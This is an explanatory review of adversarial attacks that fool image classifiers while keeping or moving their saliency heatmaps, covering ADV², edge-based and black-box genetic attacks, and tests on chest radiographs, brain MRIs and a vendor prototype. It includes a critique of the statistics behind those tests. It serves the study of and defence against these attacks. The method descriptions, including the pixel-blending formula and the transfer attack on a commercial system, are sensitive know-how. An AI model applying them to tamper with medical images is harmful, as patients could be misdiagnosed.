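The main test used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, and two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each network, Zhang, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 photographs that it classified correctly and tried to make the network assign each one to a randomly chosen wrong class. ADV² succeeded every time against the gradient, CAM and RTS versions of the system. Against MASK, it succeeded on 98% of photographs with ResNet and 96% with DenseNet. The networks gave the wrong class an average probability of at least 0.98, so preserving the heatmap barely weakened the attack on the prediction.

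They ran a second test on skin lesion images from the ISIC 2018 challenge, a competition in which software assigns each lesion one of seven diagnoses. The classifier had placed second in the competition and had a weighted accuracy of 82.27%. The table gives the average difference per pixel between the maps before and after the attack, on a scale from 0 to 1. The photograph results are for ResNet, which is also the basis of the skin classifier.

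| Saliency method | Photographs, ordinary attack | Photographs, ADV² | Skin lesions, ordinary attack | Skin lesions, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

In a separate test on Grad-CAM, the attack also succeeded on every image, and the average difference was 0.07, compared with 0.22 for an ordinary attack.

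Averages over all pixels can hide a displaced hot spot, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used intersection over union (IoU). After a threshold divides each map into hot and cold areas, IoU is the area that is hot in both maps divided by the area that is hot in at least one. ADV² averaged above 0.5 for all four methods on photographs, with RTS above 0.9, and above 0.62 for every method on skin lesions. The researchers counted a map as plausible if it scored more than 0.5, a rule they took from object detection. This standard is lenient, because two hot spots of equal size score 0.5 even when a third of the new spot lies outside the old one. That would matter little for a collapsed lobe, but it could matter for a small nodule. The researchers also described the maps as visually indistinguishable, based on their own comparison of samples.

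The attack can also warp the image by shifting pixels slightly sideways or up and down, instead of changing their brightness. The resulting maps were again much closer to the originals than those from an ordinary pixel-shifting attack. MASK resisted this version better than the other three methods did.

### The prediction-interpretation gap

The original map might be easy to preserve because the object is still in the picture. To rule this out, Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran the attack on ResNet with target maps unrelated to the image. Each target map was a rectangle or circle of random size and position, paired with a random wrong class. The attack changed the prediction on 99% of images with MASK and on all of them with the other three methods. The CAM maps were an average distance of 0.04 from the random shape and 0.50 from the original map. The gradient maps matched the shape less closely,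 at 0.10 from the shape and 0.16 from the original.

In a further test, the attacker tried to match the heatmap of a different photograph, whose class was neither the original image's true class nor the one the attacker wanted predicted. The attack again changed every prediction as intended, with an average probability of at least 0.99. An image could therefore show one class, be labelled as a second and have the heatmap of a third.

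Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this partial independence of classifier and map the prediction-interpretation gap. They suspect it arises because each saliency method captures only one aspect of what the network does, so an attacker has to keep only that aspect looking normal. Gradient maps use the slope of the output, CAM uses the deep feature maps, MASK uses the relation between the input and the prediction, and RTS relies on an encoder that may not behave like the classifier.

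If this is right, a perturbation that preserves one kind of map should fail to preserve the others, and the researchers did find low transfer between methods. Perturbations built to preserve the gradient map moved the CAM map by 0.24 on average, no better than the 0.22 of an ordinary attack, which ignores maps. But perturbations built for CAM gave some protection to other maps, moving the RTS map by 0.13 and the MASK map by 0.18, compared with 0.22 and 0.28 for an ordinary attack. Those built for MASK moved the RTS map by 0.74, far more than an ordinary attack did. Low transfer fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since transfer could also be low just because the attack's loss leaves out the other maps.

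### Confining the changes to edges

The first successors to ADV² were designed to make the perturbation harder to see. *AdvEdge*, by Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, weights each pixel's change by the edge strength at that point, so most of the noise falls on outlines rather than smooth areas. A variant, AdvEdge+, alters only pixels where the edge strength exceeds a threshold. Both need the same white-box access as ADV². On 10,000 photographs, all three attacks changed the prediction every time.

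These papers also partly replicate ADV², using its original code on a newer set of photographs. The success rate was similar, but the models gave the wrong class a lower probability. With ResNet, that probability averaged 92% for attacks that protected the gradient map, 70% for RTS, 57% for CAM and 54% for MASK, compared with at least 98% in the original paper. Abdukhamidov and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to differences in the dataset and models. Their search was also shorter, at 300 steps against 800 to 1,200 in the original, which may have contributed.

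The longer version of the work gives map distances, which are harder to reconcile with the earlier results. In Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretations Cannot Be Trusted*, the rerun of ADV² on ResNet left the CAM map at a distance of 0.06 from the original, close to the 0.05 that Zhang, Wang and colleagues had found. For MASK the distance was 0.55, compared with 0.09. The two papers may not scale their maps in the same way, but the figures within the 2022 paper point in the same direction:

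| Map measured | Distance when ADV² protected this map | Distance when ADV² protected one of the other maps |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.081 | 0.093 to 0.117 |
| CAM | 0.063 | 0.246 to 0.281 |
| MASK | 0.545 | 0.523 to 0.626 |
| RTS | 0.098 | 0.092 to 0.099 |

Designing the perturbation to preserve the CAM map reduced the change in that map about fourfold. Designing it to preserve the MASK or RTS map made hardly any difference in this rerun, since perturbations aimed at other maps preserved those two about as well. The evidence that an attacker can keep a map stable is therefore strongest for CAM, the closest of the four to Grad-CAM.

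Abdukhamidov and colleagues conclude that the edge-based attacks preserve maps better than ADV² and transfer significantly better between saliency methods, but most of the differences are small. For example, after an attack that protected the gradient map, the distance of the CAM map fell from 0.246 to 0.241. The edge-based attacks improved more clearly on image noise, needing less than ADV² when they changed pixel values, though they needed more when they shifted pixels.

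All three attacks failed on some images. If the original heatmap was scattered over the whole picture, the search often found no perturbation that satisfied both goals. Images near the boundary between two classes were also hard to attack, because a small change could move the CAM map to another object in the picture. On ResNet, the computing time per image was about 9 seconds for RTS, 15 for CAM and 190 for MASK.

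### Attacks without the target's weights

In 2023 the AdvEdge group built black-box attacks that start from a substitute classifier. The attacker must also submit images to the target and read its output scores, but does not need access to the target's saliency map.

The attack starts with perturbed images that AdvEdge produced using the attacker's own classifier. It then improves them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly picks two of the images at random and submits both to the target classifier. The algorithm combines the more successful image with the less successful one, adds a few random changes, and replaces the less successful one with the result. It stops when the target misclassifies an image.

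*Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 1,000 photographs with CAM maps. Attacks that started from ResNet changed DenseNet's prediction on 99% of the photographs, with an average of 210 submissions each. Attacks that started from DenseNet changed ResNet's prediction on all of them, with an average of 189. The same group's larger study, *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), covers four network designs, two sets of photographs, and both gradient and CAM maps. Its attack, QuScore, succeeded 95% to 100% of the time with an average of about 150 submissions, and the similarity of the maps was above 80%. The finished images also worked against other networks 69% of the time on average.

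The genetic search scores images only by the target's prediction. The starting images preserve the map on the attacker's own classifier, but they may not preserve it on the target. In the smaller study, this preservation carried over between two networks trained on the same photographs, with CAM as the saliency method. It would be less likely to carry over if the attacker guessed the wrong saliency method, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between methods. To attack a medical product, the attacker would also need a substitute classifier trained on comparable images. Software that returned only "present" or "absent" would not supply the scores that guide the search.

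### Changing the model instead of the image

An attacker who can alter a classifier's weights can make its saliency maps misleading. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned trained image classifiers with an extra loss term that rewarded misleading saliency maps. The maps for unperturbed images changed radically, while accuracy stayed close to its original level.

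*Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger, 2023) combines manipulated saliency maps with a backdoor, a hidden response that a model learns to a particular pattern in the image, called the trigger. When the trigger appears, the prediction changes, and the saliency map either conceals the trigger or highlights an entirely different part of the image. The attacker must control the training or the stored weights. Once the altered model is in use, however, the attacker only has to place the trigger on an image and doesn't need to compute a new perturbation for each one.

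### Moving the heatmap while the prediction stays

Map-shifting attacks reverse the aims of the ADV² loss by changing the heatmap while keeping the prediction. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, trace them to Ghorbani and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that small perturbations can disrupt an explanation without changing the predicted class. In the same year, Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated the map while penalising any change in the prediction. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo note that such attacks received little attention because they required access to the model and usually many steps of computation, which made them seem impractical.

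Their own attack, published in November 2025, takes a single step and uses no weights or gradients. The attacker needs the target's predictions and its saliency maps. Suppose the classifier says "dog" and its second choice is "cat". The attacker takes the cat picture that the classifier is most confident about, obtains its saliency map, and selects the pixels that count most towards "cat". They then blend these pixels faintly into the dog picture:

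new pixel = (1 − α) × dog pixel + α × cat pixel

All other pixels are unchanged. The aim is to add enough evidence of a cat to change the heatmap but not the prediction.

The researchers tried this on ImageNet photographs with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP, which compares the image with a range of baselines. The maps changed considerably more than under random noise of the same nominal strength. The probability of the predicted class changed by less than 5% on average, except at high values of α, where the change could exceed 10%.

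Pesce and colleagues acknowledge that their strongest settings can be quite visible. They varied α from 0.03 to 0.15, which allows a pixel to change by up to about 8 grey levels at the lower end and 38 at the upper end. Their attack also altered the images somewhat more than the random noise did, as measured by SSIM, so part of its advantage may come from the larger change. They measured the total change in the map's scores, which can be large in a speckled gradient map even if the region a person would notice stays where it was.

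They tested both ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B16, a vision transformer. A vision transformer of this kind cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how much weight each patch should give to every other patch. Under the attack, ViT-B16's predictions changed less than ResNet-18's, but its saliency maps changed more.

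## What happened when this was tried on chest radiographs?

Both kinds of attack work on chest radiographs. Zhang, Chao and colleagues made two accurate classifiers rank nearly every pair of patients in the wrong order while the heatmaps stayed fairly similar. They also moved the heatmaps to a corner of the image without changing the classifiers' accuracy. They first described the map-shifting attacks in a 2021 preprint, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Explainability in Medical AI*. A 2022 conference paper, *Overlooked Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps*, followed, and the 2024 journal article added more experiments, a mathematical analysis and a test with radiologists.

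The images came from CheXpert, a public collection of 223,648 chest radiographs from 64,740 patients. The researchers kept the 191,229 frontal views, using 191,027 to develop the classifiers and the other 202 as the test set. The attack results come from those 202 radiographs, although the abstract describes an evaluation on 191,229.

The two classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121, are convolutional networks that each scored five findings: atelectasis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), consolidation (lung tissue that contains fluid or other material instead of air), edema (excess fluid in the lungs) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The researchers perturbed each of the 202 test images once for every combination of finding and saliency method, which produced 7,070 perturbed images per network (202 × 5 × 7). As in ADV², the search had one goal for the prediction and another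 for the map. The main article does not give the limit ε on the size of the perturbation. The evidence that the changes are hard to see comes from a test in which two radiologists picked out the perturbed image in 23.3% and 44.8% of pairs.

### A reversed ranking

Both classifiers had an average AUC of 0.88 on the original radiographs. The table shows their AUC after the map-preserving attack and the SSIM between the heatmaps before and after it. All values are averages over the five findings.

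| Saliency method | ResNet-152, AUC after | ResNet-152, SSIM of maps | DenseNet-121, AUC after | DenseNet-121, SSIM of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Gradient times image | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
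| XRAI | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Reversing the order of all the scores would give 0.12, because the 88% of pairs that were in the right order would now be wrong and the other 12% would be right. To reach 0.02, the attack had to reverse the correct rankings and leave most of the existing mistakes in place, which is very hard to do without knowing which patients have the finding.

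The researchers' derivation confirms that the attack used this knowledge, because the attack increases the classifier's loss against the annotated label. The main text instead describes the attack as flipping the classifier's answer from "present" to "absent" or the reverse. But if the classifier had already missed an effusion, the attack in the derivation would push its score still lower, not flip its answer.

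The perturbations therefore carry information about the diagnosis. Reversing the scores of an attacked classifier with an AUC of 0.02 would give an AUC of 0.98, better than the original 0.88. An attacker could plausibly know the diagnosis, since someone with access to the radiograph may also have the report. But the AUC comes from a test in which the attacker altered every image according to its label, so it does not estimate how much accuracy would fall at a hospital where somebody tampered with a few scans.

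The AUC does put a limit on how well the software could do at any reporting threshold. Every patient with the finding whom the software still flags ranks above every patient without it whom the software still clears, so all such pairs are in the right order. Hence

(share of positives flagged) × (share of negatives cleared) ≤ AUC

With an AUC of 0.02, software that cleared half of the patients without the finding could flag at most 4% of those with it. A threshold low enough to catch most patients with the finding would also flag almost everyone else.

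### Moving the heatmap to a corner

In the map-shifting attack, the target map was a square in the top right corner of the image, where chest radiographs don't normally show findings. The AUC stayed at 0.88 for both classifiers and every saliency method. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis remained consistent with the original 58.1% after the highlighting had moved towards the corner in all seven kinds of map.

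| Saliency method | SSIM with original map, ResNet-152 | SSIM with original map, DenseNet-121 | SSIM with corner square, ResNet-152 | SSIM with corner square, DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times image | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
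| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The similarity scores overstate how well the heatmaps match the square, because the target map is blank everywhere else and SSIM gives matching blank areas a score close to 1. If the square covered a sixteenth of the image, a completely blank heatmap would score around 0.9 against the target map. The example images and the drop in similarity to the original map are better evidence. Grad-CAM's heatmaps matched the square least well, perhaps because their coarse cells cannot reproduce sharp edges, but they also changed most from the originals.

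Radiologists who saw such maps beside correct findings could come to ignore a classifier that was working normally.

### Is an SSIM of 0.77 "unchanged"?

In the map-preserving attack, the evidence that the maps stayed the same is an average SSIM between 0.76 and 0.88. Where two windows have the same mean brightness and the same variance σ², the SSIM formula reduces, apart from its small constant, to the correlation between their pixels:

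SSIM ≈ σ₁₂ / σ² = r

An SSIM of 0.77 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.77, so one map would account for 59% (0.77 squared) of the variation in the other. That is a strong resemblance. Blank areas can also raise the average. If half of the windows are blank in both maps and score 1, the rest need to average only 0.54 for the overall average to be 0.77.

The map-shifting results give a baseline for these scores, since gradient maps still had an SSIM of 0.46 or 0.47 with the original after their heat had moved to the corner. The preserved gradient maps, at 0.77 and 0.78, are a little more than halfway from that baseline to a perfect match. Grad-CAM fell to 0.32 when its heat moved, so its preserved maps are about two thirds of the way to a perfect match on DenseNet and about four fifths on ResNet. The preserved maps can fairly be called similar to the originals, but not unchanged.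 The averages also don't show whether the hottest spot stayed over the same part of the lung, which is what a radiologist would check. The intersection-over-union score that Zhang, Wang and colleagues used for ADV² would be more informative here.

The maps' SSIM under an ordinary attack, which makes no attempt to preserve them, also matters. If it fell to 0.4, a radiologist might notice an ordinary attack and would be at risk mainly from an attacker who deliberately preserved the map. If it stayed near 0.77, the map would give little warning of any attack. Zhang, Chao and colleagues do not include this comparison in their main results, but their test of transfer between saliency methods partly substitutes for it.

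### One perturbation, seven maps

For this test, the researchers drew the other six maps for radiographs they had perturbed to preserve the integrated-gradients map. The attack was not designed to preserve or change those six. Tables accompanying the preprint list results for each finding and allow a comparison with attacks designed for each map. The values below are averages from those tables over the five findings.

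| Map measured | ResNet-152, attack preserved this map | ResNet-152, attack preserved integrated gradients | DenseNet-121, attack preserved this map | DenseNet-121, attack preserved integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gradient times image | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
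| SmoothGrad | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| XRAI | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Some of these averages differ from those in the journal article, possibly because the numbers come from different runs. For DenseNet with Grad-CAM, the preprint tables average 0.81 and the article reports 0.76. Small differences in the table therefore mean little.

With that caution, designing the attack to preserve the gradient map made almost no difference to how well that map was preserved. Guided Grad-CAM on both networks and XRAI on DenseNet scored higher when the attack was designed for integrated gradients instead. One possible reason is that the methods overlap. XRAI uses integrated gradients and guided Grad-CAM includes a gradient map, so preserving the integrated-gradients map could also preserve the others. Another possible reason is that the maps hardly respond to small perturbations. If so, the problem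 is worse than a map-preserving attack suggests, since even an attacker who made no attempt to preserve the heatmaps would leave them looking normal. Running an ordinary attack, one not designed to preserve any map, on the same radiographs would show which explanation is right.

Grad-CAM was the exception, since including it in the attack's search did help preserve its heatmap. On DenseNet, the Grad-CAM map had an SSIM of 0.60 when the attack was designed for integrated gradients and 0.81 when it was designed for Grad-CAM. On ResNet, the values were 0.76 and 0.86.

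Transfer was good on radiographs but low in the ADV² experiments. This may be because Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared methods from four different families, while the seven methods here all use gradients of the network's output. Where the two studies overlap, they agree fairly well. In the ADV² experiments, perturbations that preserved the gradient map moved the CAM map about as much as an ordinary attack did. On radiographs, the map from Grad-CAM, the method most similar to CAM, gained least from preserving integrated gradients.

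Zhang, Chao and colleagues conclude from the transfer test that several saliency methods can agree with each other while all failing to reflect the prediction. Their results support this, since the AUC was at most 0.02 on these images while most of the maps kept an SSIM above 0.7. Gradient, SmoothGrad and XRAI maps are related calculations, so a developer who displays them side by side gets less assurance from their agreement than from three independent checks.

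Transfer was more uneven when the attack moved the map. Perturbations that moved the integrated-gradients map to the square in the corner also moved the plain gradient map there, and its SSIM with the square was about 0.9 on both networks. SmoothGrad's SSIM with the square was only 0.27 on ResNet and 0.34 on DenseNet. Grad-CAM's was 0.60 and 0.28, and its SSIM with its original map stayed at or above 0.70. The preprint tables give the same transfer figures for all five findings, including an AUC of 0.88 for atelectasis, whose own AUC was 0.83. The figures are probably averages, so we can't tell from them whether transfer depended on the finding.

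### The prediction-saliency correlation

Zhang, Chao and colleagues introduced the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) to summarise each saliency method in one number. PSC is meant to measure whether the saliency map changes when the prediction does. Earlier work in medical imaging by Arun and colleagues had tested whether saliency maps locate abnormalities and whether they are repeatable across separately trained models.

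The calculation starts by measuring how much each prediction and each map changed. Both measurements use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q through their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For a yes-or-no finding, the natural distribution is the pair (p, 1 − p). When the probability of atelectasis falls from 67.1% to 2%, the divergence between (0.671, 0.329) and (0.02, 0.98) is about 0.40. Treating a heatmap as a distribution requires rescaling its scores to add up to 1, so a map that fades evenly counts as unchanged. The divergence also ignores distance, so a hot spot that moves just clear of its old position scores the same as one that moves to the other lung.

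Each test image then has a prediction change aᵢ and a map change bᵢ. PSC is the Pearson correlation between them:

PSC = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²]

where ā and b̄ are the averages over all images. It runs from −1 to 1, and Zhang, Chao and colleagues regard values above 0.5 as high. None of their saliency methods came close to that.

| Saliency method | Map-preserving attack, ResNet-152 | Map-preserving attack, DenseNet-121 | Map-shifting attack, ResNet-152 | Map-shifting attack, DenseNet-121 |
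|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times image | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| XRAI | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The maximum PSC values in the abstract and the table differ by only 0.01, which is too little to matter. For the map-preserving attack, the abstract gives 0.25 and the table 0.26. For the map-shifting attack, the abstract gives 0.12 and the table 0.13. The abstract also gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.38 for the 0.25 figure. The standard formula gives the same interval for a correlation of 0.25 across 202 images, which suggests that each PSC value was calculated across the 202 test images.

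PSC can mislead because a correlation measures whether two quantities vary together, not how large they are. Suppose an attack changes four predictions by 0.60, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.63, and their maps by 0.50, 0.47, 0.52 and 0.49. Every reversed prediction comes with a drastically different map, as the sensitivity criterion requires, but PSC is −0.50. Now suppose the predictions change by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the maps by 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004. Nobody could see the difference in the maps, but PSC is 1, its maximum.

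The spread of the prediction changes also affects the result. If each map change equals β times the prediction change plus unrelated variation, then

PSC = βσₐ / √(β²σₐ² + σₑ²)

where σₐ is the standard deviation of the prediction changes and σₑ that of the unrelated variation. When βσₐ equals σₑ, PSC is 0.71, which counts as high. If the attack makes the prediction changes four times more uniform and nothing else is different, PSC falls to 0.24, about the level in the table. The maps respond to the predictions just as strongly in both cases. A map-preserving attack tries to change every prediction a lot, so it may well produce changes of similar size. The main article does not report their spread, so the low values could come from unresponsive maps, uniform prediction changes or both.

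The design of the map-shifting attack almost guarantees a low PSC. The attacker keeps every prediction constant, so σₐ is close to zero and there is almost no variation in the predictions to correlate with changes in the maps. A map that did not change would also tend to have a PSC near zero. The low values therefore show that the attack kept the predictions constant, while the SSIM scores are the evidence that the maps were not robust.

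Ranking saliency methods by PSC would not rank them by how much their maps change when the prediction reverses. In the published results for ResNet, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients were about equally stable under the map-preserving attack, with SSIMs of 0.86 and 0.84, but their PSCs were 0.25 and 0.04. In the transfer test on the same network, the Grad-CAM map changed more, with an average SSIM of 0.76, but its PSC was lower, at about 0.11.

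In the preprint's tables for the map-preserving attack, the AUC and SSIM differ between findings, but each network's row of PSC values is identical for all five, to two decimal places. The journal article reports the same rows as averages over the findings. Fourteen separate correlations would not come out the same for five different diseases. Most likely, somebody copied the averages into each table. That would leave the averages intact, but it would mean that the tables contain no information on how PSC varies between findings.

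Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction–Saliency Correlation (PSC) for evaluating saliency methods in radiology AI*, a catalogue entry on the website of the Radiological Society of North America, recommend using PSC to validate a saliency method before relying on its maps. The test set should cover a wide range of prediction changes, with some perturbations that leave the prediction unchanged, some that change it slightly and some that reverse it. A validator should also report the average size of the map change in each group. The case against the maps in the 2024 article doesn't depend on PSC, because an AUC of 0.05 or less together with an SSIM of at least 0.76 shows that a familiar-looking heatmap can accompany a reversed answer.

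### A vendor's prototype

All the attacks so far were white-box. Zhang, Chao and colleagues also tested a commercial vendor's chest radiograph prototype without access to its architecture or weights. They computed perturbations using three of their own classifiers and submitted the altered radiographs to the prototype, which generated its own heatmaps. The test covered four of the original five findings, leaving out edema because the prototype did not cover it.

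The prototype's average AUC fell by 8.6% (p < 0.01), while the SSIM of its heatmaps was above 0.88 for all four findings. The main article doesn't give the starting AUC or say whether 8.6% is a relative change or a difference in percentage points. A starting AUC of 0.88 would fall to about 0.80 either way.

This attack was much weaker than the white-box one, but it required much less from the attacker. Unlike the black-box attacks by Abdukhamidov and colleagues, it relied on transfer alone, so someone who could insert images into a hospital's system would not need the vendor's scores beforehand.

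The high SSIM is harder to interpret than in the white-box tests. A heatmap should stay the same when the perturbation fails to change the prediction, and the AUC fell only modestly, so the average of 0.88 could come largely from images on which the attack failed. The article shows four cases in which the predicted probability changed a lot and the heatmap only slightly, but the average SSIM for just the images whose prediction changed would be needed to tell how often this happens. The main article also has no comparison with random noise of the same size, which would show how much of the 8.6% came from the attack's design.

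The AUC may understate the damage, because many of the prototype's answers at a fixed threshold could have changed even though its AUC fell only slightly.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues take the result as evidence that their concerns extend to commercial systems trained on very large amounts of data. The result shows that perturbations generated with home-made classifiers can reduce the accuracy of a vendor's model. But this was only one vendor's system, and the methods section describes it as a research prototype, although a figure caption calls it commercially available software.

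### Brain scans and newer models

Zhang, Chao and colleagues repeated the map-preserving and map-shifting attacks on a ResNet-50 trained to classify brain tumours on a public dataset of 7,022 MRI images. They report similar conclusions for both attacks, so the effect is not limited to radiographs or to the two networks trained on them.

The brain classifier chooses among several classes, so it matters which class the map is for. Zhang, Chao and colleagues define the map in their derivation by the logit of the annotated class. The heatmap for an attacked image is therefore still the map for the correct diagnosis, even though the classifier now predicts another. Software that drew the map for the predicted class would be harder to fool. ADV² fooled such software on photographs and skin lesions, but the tests on radiographs and brain scans did not cover this case if they followed the derivation.

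ResNet and DenseNet are older designs, and many developers now build on foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of data and then adapted to particular tasks. *Secure Diagnostics* (2025) warns that foundation models for medical imaging are also prone to adversarial attacks that cause critical misclassifications. The warning covers only attacks on the prediction. Whether the heatmap would stay the same depends on the network and the saliency method, as the difference between Grad-CAM and the other maps on DenseNet shows.

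## Can radiologists pick out the perturbed radiographs?

A map-preserving attack would achieve little if the altered radiograph looked wrong to the person reading it. Researchers often assume it won't. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), for instance, describes such perturbations as "often imperceptible to human observers". Zhang, Chao and colleagues tested this assumption with two radiologists, both co-authors of the study. One had 15 years of experience in thoracic imaging and the other had 2.

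Each radiologist first studied 150 pairs of radiographs with labels showing which image was perturbed. Working separately, they then had to identify the perturbed image in each of 270 unlabelled pairs, which showed an original and its perturbed version in random order. Of these pairs, 120 came from the map-preserving attack and 150 from the map-shifting attack.

The radiologist with 15 years of experience identified the perturbed image in 121 pairs (44.8%), and the one with 2 years in 63 (23.3%). Zhang, Chao and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot even for an experienced specialist.

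### Scores below chance

The right comparison for these percentages is 50%, because a reader who sees no difference and guesses will be right about half the time. Over 270 pairs, guessing gives 135 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of

√(270 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 8.2

Since the order within each pair was random, a habit such as always choosing the left image would also give a score of about 135.

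The senior radiologist's score of 121 is 1.7 standard deviations below that average. Guessing produces a score at least this far from 135, in either direction, about one time in ten. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologist's underlying rate is about 39% to 51%, so the result is compatible with guessing.

The junior radiologist's score of 63 (23.3%) is 8.8 standard deviations below the average for guessing. Guessing on every pair would give a score that low less than once in a billion billion tests. Someone who couldn't tell the images apart, and answered every time, would have scored about twice as high, so the low score isn't especially clear evidence that the images looked alike.

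One explanation is that this reader saw a difference but attached it to the wrong image, for example by taking the perturbed version for the cleaner original. With every choice reversed, the score would have been 207 out of 270, or 76.7%. An answer key with swapped labels would have the same effect. The other explanation is that the readers could leave a pair undecided and the researchers counted undecided pairs as errors. Zhang, Chao and colleagues mention no such option in the accepted manuscript or the journal version's abstract, but they also don't state in the manuscript that an answer was compulsory.

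The same two scores can therefore describe very different readers:

| Assumption | 15 years of experience | 2 years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Answered every pair, scored correctly | 121 of 270 right (44.8%) | 63 of 270 right (23.3%) |
| Answered every pair, labels swapped | 149 of 270 right (55.2%) | 207 of 270 right (76.7%) |
| Left some pairs undecided, guessed on the rest | About 242 answered, 28 undecided | About 126 answered, 144 undecided |
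| Left some pairs undecided, right whenever they answered | 121 answered, 149 undecided | 63 answered, 207 undecided |

Undecided pairs seem the more likely explanation for the junior radiologist's score. After 150 labelled examples, a reader who could see the difference should have known which image was perturbed. A swapped answer key would probably have affected both readers, though the senior radiologist's score is too close to chance to rule that out. But if undecided pairs counted as errors, the scores don't measure how well the readers could see the perturbations, because the third and fourth rows of the table give the same percentages. The number of undecided pairs, or each reader's individual answers, would show which explanation is right. Zhang, Chao and colleagues say that the detailed data from the reader test are available on request.

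The senior radiologist's result is better evidence of difficulty than the lower score. If this radiologist answered every pair, then 15 years of experience, labelled practice and a direct comparison with the original were not enough to do measurably better than guessing. The abstract's summary, that the experts had "less than 44.8% correctness", implies that the lower score is the stronger evidence.

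### Does experience help?

Zhang, Chao and colleagues write that the senior radiologist was substantially better at identifying altered radiographs. They think the difference between the two scores suggests that clinical expertise may be associated with an ability to discern subtle perturbations.

The scores differ by far more than chance would explain, but that doesn't show that the senior radiologist was better at spotting the perturbed radiographs. Flipping a coin would have an expected score of 50%, which is higher than either radiologist's. If the junior radiologist saw the differences and mislabelled them, that reader was the more perceptive of the two, because 23.3% is much further from 50% than 44.8% is. If the readers could leave pairs undecided, the senior radiologist may just have been more willing to guess. In the third row of the table, two readers who see no differences get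 exactly these scores.

The study had only one reader at each level of experience, so even two scores well above 50% would be little evidence about the effect of experience. Two people also differ in eyesight, patience, familiarity with the project and time spent on each pair. To separate experience from these factors, researchers would need to recruit several readers at each level and require them all to answer.

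### An easier task than the one in a clinic

Unlike a radiologist at work, the readers knew that one image in every pair was perturbed, had practised on labelled examples, and had the original for comparison. In a hospital, an attacker would replace the original, so the radiologist would see only the perturbed image. Earlier radiographs of the same patient might be available, but differences in posture, breathing and exposure would be much larger than the perturbation.

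Signal detection theory, the standard model for tests of this kind, gives an idea of how much the second image helps. Let d′ be the distance between the average impressions that original and perturbed images make on a reader, measured in standard deviations of those impressions. For a reader with no bias towards either answer, and as many perturbed images as originals, the expected shares of correct answers are

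side by side: Φ(d′/√2)

one at a time: Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A reader who got 76.7% of pairs right, as the junior radiologist would have with swapped labels, has a d′ of about 1.03 and would judge about 70% of single images correctly. The real loss would probably be greater, because two versions of one radiograph share the same anatomy, while single images also differ from patient to patient.

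A 70% success rate would be of little practical use if attacks were rare. With one perturbed radiograph in 1,000, this reader would catch about 70% of the perturbed images but also suspect 30% of the normal ones, so only about one in 430 suspected images would be perturbed.

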